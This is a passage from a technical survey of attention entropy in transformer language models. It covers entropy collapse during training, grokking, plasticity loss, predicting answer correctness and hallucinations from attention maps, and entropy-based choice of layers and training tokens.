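Entropy keeps falling as the variance grows beyond the range of this approximation. With 200 positions, Hong and Lee measured an entropy of 4.9 nats when the standard deviation of the scores was 1, 2.3 nats when it was 4, and 0.012 nats when it was 8.

Doubling the scores lowers the entropy because softmax exponentiates them. In the earlier example, "the film was dull" had scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3, which give an entropy of 0.67. Doubling them raises the weight on "dull" from 0.81 to 0.98 and lowers the entropy to 0.12. If the network instead divided each score by the sum of the scores, the weights would stay at 0, 0.25, 0 and 0.75 after doubling.

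Hong and Lee tested two alternatives based on this idea. ReLU kernel attention sets negative entries of the queries and keys to zero, takes their dot products and divides by the sum, so multiplying all the queries and keys by the same positive factor leaves the attention weights unchanged. QK-LayerNorm keeps softmax but normalises the queries and keys first. It can still fail if its learned scaling parameters grow without limit. This happened in some layers of a small model, and entropy fell as a result.

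In a language model with 1 billion parameters, entropy under softmax fell progressively during training while the gradients grew and the loss became unstable. Both alternatives to softmax kept entropy higher and gradients smaller. Entropy fell more abruptly in a tiny transformer with five attention layers and no MLPs. It reached zero early in training, and the gradients exploded at the same step. Attention can therefore produce this failure without the MLP layers that some researchers had blamed.

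Hong and Lee then trained the tiny model with many learning rates and measured the average gap between its final loss and the best final loss. A smaller gap means the choice of learning rate matters less.

| Attention method | Sensitivity to the learning rate |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.30 |
| Softmax with sigmaReparam | 2.18 |
| Sigmoid kernel | 1.97 |
| ELU+1 kernel | 1.95 |
| QK-LayerNorm | 1.14 |
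| ReLU kernel | 1.03 |

In this model, sigmaReparam didn't prevent entropy collapse, possibly because softmax remains sensitive to variance and $\gamma$ can still grow. But the test differs from Zhai and colleagues' experiments because Hong and Lee applied sigmaReparam only to the query, key and value matrices of a model with three numbers per position.

The results for the sigmoid and ELU+1 kernels weaken the case that entropy is the cause. Both kernels kept entropy high in the training runs that Hong and Lee plotted, yet their sensitivity was much closer to softmax's than to the ReLU kernel's. High entropy doesn't seem to be enough to make training robust. Replacing softmax does intervene on attention, but it changes the gradients and the functions a head can compute as well as the entropy.

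Hong and Lee explain the exploding gradients using the Frobenius norm of the attention map, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For $n$ rows, it ranges from 1, when every row spreads its weight evenly, to $\sqrt n$, when every row puts all its weight on one position. The norm appears in an upper bound on the gradient, so concentrated attention allows larger gradients but doesn't guarantee them. A head that always attends to the previous token also has a norm of about $\sqrt n$, and such heads are common in models that trained without trouble.

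### Why gradient descent favours low entropy

Low entropy can also develop while training goes well. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) studies a simplified attention head with one row of scores and one value vector per position, all freely trainable. Many combinations of weights and value vectors produce the same output, so the task doesn't require concentrated attention.

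Let $a_i$ be the score of position $i$, $s_i$ its weight after softmax, and $u_i$ a number that is higher the more its value vector favours the correct answer. For a classification task, gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = g\,c\,s_i, \qquad \frac{da_i}{dt} = g\,s_i\,(u_i - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_k s_k u_k$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $g$ shrinks as the predictions improve. The first equation means that positions with more weight receive larger improvements to their value vectors. The second means that positions with better-than-average value vectors gain score, while the others lose it.

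Suppose three positions start with equal weights and have $u$ values of 3, 2 and 1. The average is 2, so the first position's score rises, the third's falls and the second's initially stays the same. The first position now has the most weight, so its value vector improves fastest, which raises its score further. Varre and colleagues prove that this feedback eventually puts all the weight on the position with the best initial value vector, while the loss goes to zero.

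How concentrated attention becomes depends on how long the loss can keep falling. In classification, the loss can always fall a little further if the model becomes more confident, so training keeps pushing the attention weights toward concentration. When the head has to match a fixed target vector instead, the error disappears sooner and the weights usually stop short of full concentration. Varre and colleagues didn't see the same concentration when they replaced softmax with a sigmoid applied separately to each score, because raising one weight then doesn't lower the others.

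This also suggests how attention sinks might form. If every position needs the same output vector, the same feedback drives all the rows towards the same token. In an experiment with two-layer transformers, attention functions with positive, normalised weights led to more heads with over 90% of their attention on the first token than versions without normalisation. In a comparison of two language models with 7 billion parameters, matched in training compute, the softmax model put a larger share of its weight on the top token than the sigmoid model, as expected.

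A real head can't change each score and value vector freely, because it computes them from shared matrices, and the proofs also rely on simplified gradients. The result therefore gives a reason to expect low entropy, but it doesn't predict how low a particular head's entropy will fall. It also shows that concentrated attention doesn't necessarily mean that the task requires it or that training has failed.

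Attention that concentrates when the task doesn't require it can make a model fragile. Varre and colleagues trained classifiers on sequences in which any one token was enough to determine the correct label. With one softmax head, changing one token could easily flip the prediction. Adding heads and layers reduced the problem, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

### Sparse patterns and sudden capabilities

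In other cases a drop in entropy accompanies a clear improvement. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined checkpoints of Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied between seeds, and some small models never learned the task.

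At the same time as the jump, some heads went from nearly even attention to recognisable patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to the number the model had to copy. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so they can't show whether the patterns formed slightly before the capability.

To test the role of these patterns, Baherwani and colleagues ran the checkpoint from just before the jump but replaced the attention maps of up to 16 heads with maps from the checkpoint just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, even though the value vectors and MLPs still came from the older checkpoint. The older model could already use the information but didn't yet attend to the right places. They chose the 16 heads by their individual effects on the same prompt, so it would be useful to test the same heads on new prompts.

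A synthetic task allowed entropy to be compared with a known solution. The model saw 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss fell in sudden drops as the model learned one output bit after another. One drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, coincided with a sharp fall in the entropy of two heads, which together came to attend to the right input bits.

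They then added a bonus to the scores of the correct inputs during training, and the model learned the task almost instantly. This is stronger causal evidence than the temperature experiment, because it changes where attention goes as well as how concentrated it is. The right amount of concentration also depends on the task. Here three bits are relevant, so a head with zero entropy would miss at least two of them. A single head that attends evenly to all three has an entropy of 1.10 nats, compared with 2.77 for even attention to all 16 bits.

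### Head similarity in models that learn modular arithmetic

Small transformers that learn arithmetic with remainders often memorise their training examples first and only much later start to answer new ones correctly, a delayed improvement called grokking. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, tracked two attention measures during this process. The first is the average cosine similarity between the attention maps of all pairs of heads in a layer:

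$$\bar s = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(A_i, A_j)$$

where $m$ is the number of heads and $A_i$ is head $i$'s map written out as one long vector. The second is the standard deviation of the heads' entropies. Verma averages both over layers.

In the main experiment, similarity between the attention heads rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the model began to generalise. It later fell to 0.88 as the heads specialised, while accuracy on new examples stayed high.

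High similarity between heads doesn't show that a model has generalised, though. With very strong weight decay, which shrinks the parameters at every step, all the heads had identical attention patterns and the model failed to generalise. Its similarity of 1.000 is barely distinguishable from the 0.995 of a model that is just succeeding.

The inputs have only three tokens, which also keeps the cosine high. For example, the rows (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) put the most weight on different tokens but have a cosine of 0.92. Small changes in cosine near 1 can therefore be important, and values from three-token inputs aren't comparable with those from long texts.

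For each seed, Verma reset two of the eight heads at the point where the spread of entropies had peaked in that seed's run. This lowered the peak spread by 0.038 on average, but every model still generalised. Limiting the size of the parameters instead didn't significantly change the spread. These results suggest that the structure of the heads affects how much their entropies vary, but not that generalisation requires this variation.

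Similar transitions occurred in an LSTM, an MLP and Mamba (a recurrent design), none of which used attention. Changes in attention may be part of how a transformer learns this task, but grokking in general doesn't depend on them.

Verma also tested whether measurements at epoch 1,000 could predict which models would keep generalising over long training. On 50 new runs, the best classifier scored 0.799 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.85 that Verma had set in advance as the standard for a useful predictor. The classifier relied less on head similarity than on either the weight decay setting or the size of the parameters.

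### Lazy and collapsed heads

A model that trains for a long time can become slower to learn new material, a problem known as loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on repeated cycles of eight languages. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. All their models, from 5 to 314 million parameters, eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, though larger models generally took longer to decline.

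They measured each head's entropy on Russian text after every cycle, averaging over positions 256 to 2,048. The highest possible average was 6.92 nats. They called a head lazy if its entropy was above 90% of this maximum and collapsed if it was below 10%. These thresholds are equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 507 positions and 2 positions, respectively.

| Model | What changed in the heads |
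|---|---|
| 12 million parameters | Lazy heads increased only after learning had begun to slow |
| 53 million | Collapsed heads increased over the cycles, and one layer collapsed and later recovered |
| 106 million | Lazy heads increased before learning slowed, while collapsed heads decreased |

The patterns are so different that neither count can explain the loss of plasticity by itself. The increase in lazy heads in the 12-million-parameter model came too late to have started the decline, and the earlier increase in the largest of these three models is only correlated with the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues didn't alter the heads to see whether learning recovered. They suggest resetting parameters or adding noise to them as possible remedies, but it isn't known whether either would work for attention heads.

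The label "collapsed" covers both useful heads, such as one that always attends to the previous token, and mostly idle heads that put nearly all their weight on an empty sink.

Adding up the attention each token receives separates these two cases, because only the sink head directs nearly all its rows to the same token. As Hong and Lee point out, a sink measure discards information about individual rows, so it can't replace entropy either.

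To show that a concentrated head is harming training, researchers need to go beyond these measurements and check whether the gradients and loss become unstable at the same time, and whether a change that broadens attention restores normal training. In Baherwani and colleagues' synthetic task, entropy fell sharply just as two heads learned where to attend, so an alarm triggered by every sharp fall would have gone off then.

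## Predicting correct and incorrect answers from attention entropy

A language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. If its attention is more spread out when it is wrong, entropy could warn users without anyone having to check the answer. The usual test has four steps:

1. Give the model questions with known answers and record its attention weights as it responds.
2. Mark each response as right or wrong.
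3. Turn the weights into a score for each response, either with a fixed formula or with a small classifier trained on some of the questions.
4. Check on held-out questions whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

An answer can be flagged as likely wrong when its attention entropy is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more wrong answers but also more right ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

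Suppose three right answers have normalised entropies of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.5 and 0.8. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means that entropy separates right and wrong answers perfectly, and a value of about 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. A value well below 0.5 means that entropy is still informative, but wrong answers tend to have lower entropy than right ones.

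### One entropy value per head

In February 2026, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, applied this design to three Qwen3 models and two Llama models. They calculated the order-2 Rényi entropy of every row in every head and averaged it over the tokens of the answer. This gives one number $\bar H_k$ per head, or 448 numbers for the smallest model and 4,096 for the largest. A logistic regression then combines them:

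$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\!\left(b + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \beta_k \bar H_k\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability, and training on labelled answers sets the constant $b$ and the coefficients $\beta_k$. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes many of them to zero, so the classifier uses only some of the heads.

The questions came from three datasets. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions without any supporting text, HotpotQA contains questions that come with long passages and require facts from more than one of them, and MedMCQA contains multiple-choice medical questions. Ostmeier and colleagues trained each classifier on 50,000 questions from one dataset, then tested it on that dataset's validation set and on the other two datasets.

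The closest competing method was Lookback Lens, which trains the same kind of classifier on the ratio of attention on the prompt to attention on newly generated text. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Model | Head entropy, same dataset | Lookback Lens, same dataset | Head entropy, new dataset | Lookback Lens, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
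| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Head entropy was barely better on the dataset it was trained on, but it transferred better to new ones. It also beat simpler signals, such as the probability of the output tokens and the model's stated certainty. The best of these scored 0.07 to 0.21 lower. But this comparison favours head entropy, because the simpler signals weren't trained on labelled answers. Its average advantage over other trained classifiers was only 0.02.

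A later version of the study, *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, makes a fairer comparison. It converts each row's entropy to the trace of the softmax Jacobian and takes the plain mean over all heads, without training. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five datasets.

| Model | Mean over heads | Entropy of the output tokens | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 | 0.543 |
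| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 | 0.613 |

The plain mean scores 0.74 on average over the five models. The trained classifier in this version scored 0.87 on familiar datasets and 0.74 on new ones. On average, training on thousands of labelled answers gave no advantage over the plain mean on new datasets, which suggests that much of what the classifier learns is specific to the dataset it was trained on.

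The mean also fails on Llama-3.1-8B, where it is close to chance, even though the trained classifier reached 0.879 for that model on TriviaQA. Individual heads must therefore carry information that cancels out in the average. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) similarly reports that a few heads gave more weight to preceding tokens when the model answered correctly, and that averaging over all heads largely hid the difference.

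Ostmeier and colleagues argue that training tends to lower high attention entropies, so high entropy in a finished model may indicate material that the model never learned well. Average entropy fell over the training of OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints. But in the trained classifier, high entropy in some heads counts towards a correct answer and in others counts against it, and the researchers say their theory doesn't fully explain why.

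### Length and answer format

An entropy score can predict correctness by tracking answer length. Ostmeier and colleagues told models to answer HotpotQA questions in one to five words, yet the Llama models' answers averaged 48 tokens. Overlong answers usually fail an exact match with the reference, and attention is likely to look different in them. The February study reports average lengths but doesn't test how well length alone predicts correctness. It also doesn't normalise entropy for the number of visible positions.

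Answer format could also affect the results. Qwen3-8B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but less accurate on MedMCQA, at 39% against 50%. The prompt asked for the correct option word for word, so some of Qwen's errors may be correct options worded differently. Head entropy separated right and wrong answers on MedMCQA far better for Qwen than for Llama (0.95 against 0.74), perhaps because badly formed answers are easy to detect. Marking those answers separately would show whether format explains the difference.

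*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) compares attention entropy in safe and unsafe answers from models that process images and text, and partly controls for length. The researchers excluded answers under 1,000 characters, then checked that the average lengths of the two groups differed by no more than about 20%, with neither group consistently longer. Length is therefore unlikely to explain a systematic gap in entropy, although matching individual answers by length would be a stricter test.

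### Difficulty

Ostmeier and colleagues also trained classifiers on the question tokens alone, before the model had produced any answer. Head entropy still reached an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for a classifier that used hidden states. Head entropy reached 0.79 on TriviaQA and MedMCQA, and 0.60 on HotpotQA.

This is useful in practice, because a system could send a doubtful question to a stronger model without waiting for an answer. But it also suggests that part of the signal concerns the question rather than the particular answer. A score can reach a high AUROC just by recognising hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones then has an AUROC of 0.81, although it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same difficulty.

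Attention entropy seems to vary with problem difficulty. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, rated reasoning problems by how many of 14 language models solved them. They then measured attention entropy in six of the models on 200 problems each, averaging over all heads and layers. Entropy correlated negatively with the number of models that solved a problem (−0.41 to −0.48), meaning that attention was more diffuse on harder problems.

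These correlations are consistent but moderate. A correlation of −0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variance. The problems came from four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and their prompts can differ in length. Usama and Chang used raw entropy, and their main analysis doesn't adjust for prompt length or separate the benchmarks. A benchmark with both longer prompts and harder problems could produce such a correlation even if entropy and difficulty were unrelated within each benchmark.

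Usama and Chang also found that different models have more similar hidden states on problems they tend to fail, and they propose that diffuse attention explains this. When attention is nearly even, each model averages over its whole input, so its particular learned weights matter less. On mathematics, however, the pattern reversed, and hidden states were more similar on easy problems. They acknowledge that their entropy analysis is correlational.

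Researchers could control for question difficulty by sampling several answers to each question and testing whether attention entropy differs between the correct and incorrect ones. A difference wouldn't show that diffuse attention causes errors, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge might both attend broadly and answer wrongly. Testing for causation would require changing the attention while the model answers, as in the ablation experiments on single heads.

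### Detectors built on attention maps

Other researchers use attention maps to detect hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or that the input doesn't support. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) treats each map as a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose links are attention weights. Its method, LapEigvals, gives a classifier the largest eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that combines the links with a total for each node. In a later comparison by Ostmeier and colleagues, LapEigvals scored 0.889 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B and head entropy scored 0.879. The two figures come from different set-ups, so the small gap is weak evidence that LapEigvals is better.

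Attention sinks may explain some of these successes. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector, SinkProbe, from the attention that sink tokens receive. They also derived a mathematical relationship between sink scores and the features of earlier detectors, and concluded that those detectors implicitly depend on sinks.

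A large sink weight affects order-2 entropy even more than Shannon entropy:

| Weight on the sink | How the head divides the rest | Trace, $1-\sum_i p_i^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | All on one token | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | Evenly over 100 tokens | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | Evenly over 100 tokens | 0.75 |

Rearranging everything outside the sink changes the trace by 0.04, while reducing the sink's share from 0.8 to 0.5 changes it by 0.39. A classifier trained on head entropies could therefore be learning mostly how active each head is. The February study doesn't remove the first token or report its weight separately, so its results could reflect a change in either head activity or how broadly heads attend to content.

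SinkProbe also links hallucination to a shift in attention from being spread over the input to concentrating on sinks. In a head with one dominant sink, that shift would usually mean lower entropy, whereas the plain mean in Ostmeier and colleagues' study treats higher entropy as a sign of error. Both can hold if entropy rises in some heads and falls in others, but a rule such as "wrong answers have diffuse attention" is too simple. SinkProbe's classifier relied most on sinks with long value vectors, which suggests that idle heads with empty sinks aren't the whole explanation.

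More elaborate detectors combine several signals. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) uses several summaries of the attention weights to locate hallucinated tokens. The method needs training data in which people have marked the false passages, and the researchers tested it only in English on two models. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) present a detector called CHARM in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*. It applies a neural network to a graph of tokens, with features from both attention and activations. They prove that CHARM can reproduce earlier attention-based rules, and it consistently outperformed other leading methods. But because it also uses activations, its accuracy doesn't show how well attention alone predicts hallucinations.

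All of these are new detectors, so none independently repeats the head-entropy study. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a relevant null result. It examines why language models miscount lists of identical words, and tests whether attention collapses onto a few of the copies. In all five models, average entropy over the list was nearly the same in the condition where counting failed and in one where it worked (2.17 and 2.13 in Llama-3.2-1B, for example). This is good evidence against a general collapse, but the averages cover whole layers, so they could hide opposite changes in individual heads.

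### Highest or lowest entropy for choosing a layer

If entropy marks where a model holds reliable information, it should also help to improve answers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* tests this with DoLa, a method that compares the final layer $L$ with an earlier layer $l$. For each token $x$ that the final layer finds plausible, the score is

$$\log \frac{q_L(x)}{q_l(x)}$$

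where $q_L$ and $q_l$ are the next-token probabilities read from the two layers. The score favours tokens whose probability has risen between them. The original DoLa chooses the earlier layer whose next-token probabilities have the largest JSD from the final layer's. The new rules use attention averaged over heads, and choose the layer with the largest JSD from the final layer's attention, the highest entropy or the lowest entropy.

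The table shows scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using its MC3 measure for questions with several correct options.

| Model | No contrast | DoLa | Attention JSD | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20.6 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 22.4 | 32.9 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.6 | 33.0 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 24.8 | 32.7 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
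| Gemma-7B | 24.6 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.6 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 29.9 | 29.9 |

The lowest-entropy and highest-entropy rules gave similar results in most models. The lowest-entropy rule scored much higher in LLaMA-7B and in the smaller Phi-2 (34.8 against 28.7 in Phi-2), but the highest-entropy rule scored slightly higher in the three larger LLaMA models. On FACTOR, which asks for the factually correct continuation of a text, the two rules differed by at most 0.9 points in these six models.

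Most of the gain over ordinary decoding therefore comes from contrasting layers, whichever rule picks the layer. Choosing a layer at random would show how much any of the rules adds, but the study doesn't include that control. A fixed layer would also be a useful control, because attention JSD picked layer 16 for over 80% of tokens when LLaMA-7B answered TruthfulQA. The researchers also used validation scores to choose each rule's range of candidate layers, so in some models the highest- and lowest-entropy rules chose from different layers.

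LLaMA-7B scored 38.4 with lowest entropy measured in head 6 alone, better than with the average of all heads. Head 6 also came first in three of five random subsets of 100 questions, so its success was not confined to a few questions. But all the subsets came from TruthfulQA, and showing that the head is generally useful would require a different benchmark.

### Which tokens to learn from

Entropy can also vary within a single response. Li and colleagues used it to study reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, in which a model writes out solutions and receives a reward if the final answer is right. The reward applies to the whole response, so ordinary training treats all its tokens alike. They ranked the tokens in each Qwen3-8B-Base response by normalised attention entropy in layer 20, then trained only on either the lowest or the highest fifth.

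| Tokens used in training | AIME competition problems | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 33.70 |
| Lowest 20% by attention entropy | 5.60 | 31.72 |
| Highest 20%, all runs | 4.62 | 22.10 |
| Highest 20%, runs that didn't collapse | 12.31 | 35.80 |
| Tokens with the most uncertain predictions | 1.84 | 34.35 |
| All, with emphasis moving from low to high entropy | 9.75 | 37.15 |
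| All, with emphasis moving from high to low entropy | 3.78 | 36.85 |

Training on low-entropy tokens was stable but limited. With high-entropy tokens, five of eight runs collapsed, for example by producing very short responses. The other three did well on the hardest problems, but selecting runs by their outcome makes the method look better than it is. Li and colleagues therefore treat those three runs as a hint that high-entropy tokens contain something useful, not as a fair comparison.

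This study has better controls than most. Training on only the beginning or end of each response didn't reproduce the results, so position doesn't explain them. Attention entropy also correlated only weakly with uncertainty about the next token (−0.19 over 97,995 response tokens).

The last two rows of the table keep every token and change only how much each one counts. Both orders raised the average, so most of that gain doesn't depend on starting with low-entropy tokens, although the AIME score does. The main comparisons don't include a version that assigns the same changing weights to tokens at random. Such a version would show whether the improvement requires attention entropy or only uneven weighting.

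Li and colleagues believe that high-entropy tokens combine many parts of the solution so far. If they are right, treating every such token as a sign of error would also flag steps needed for correct reasoning.
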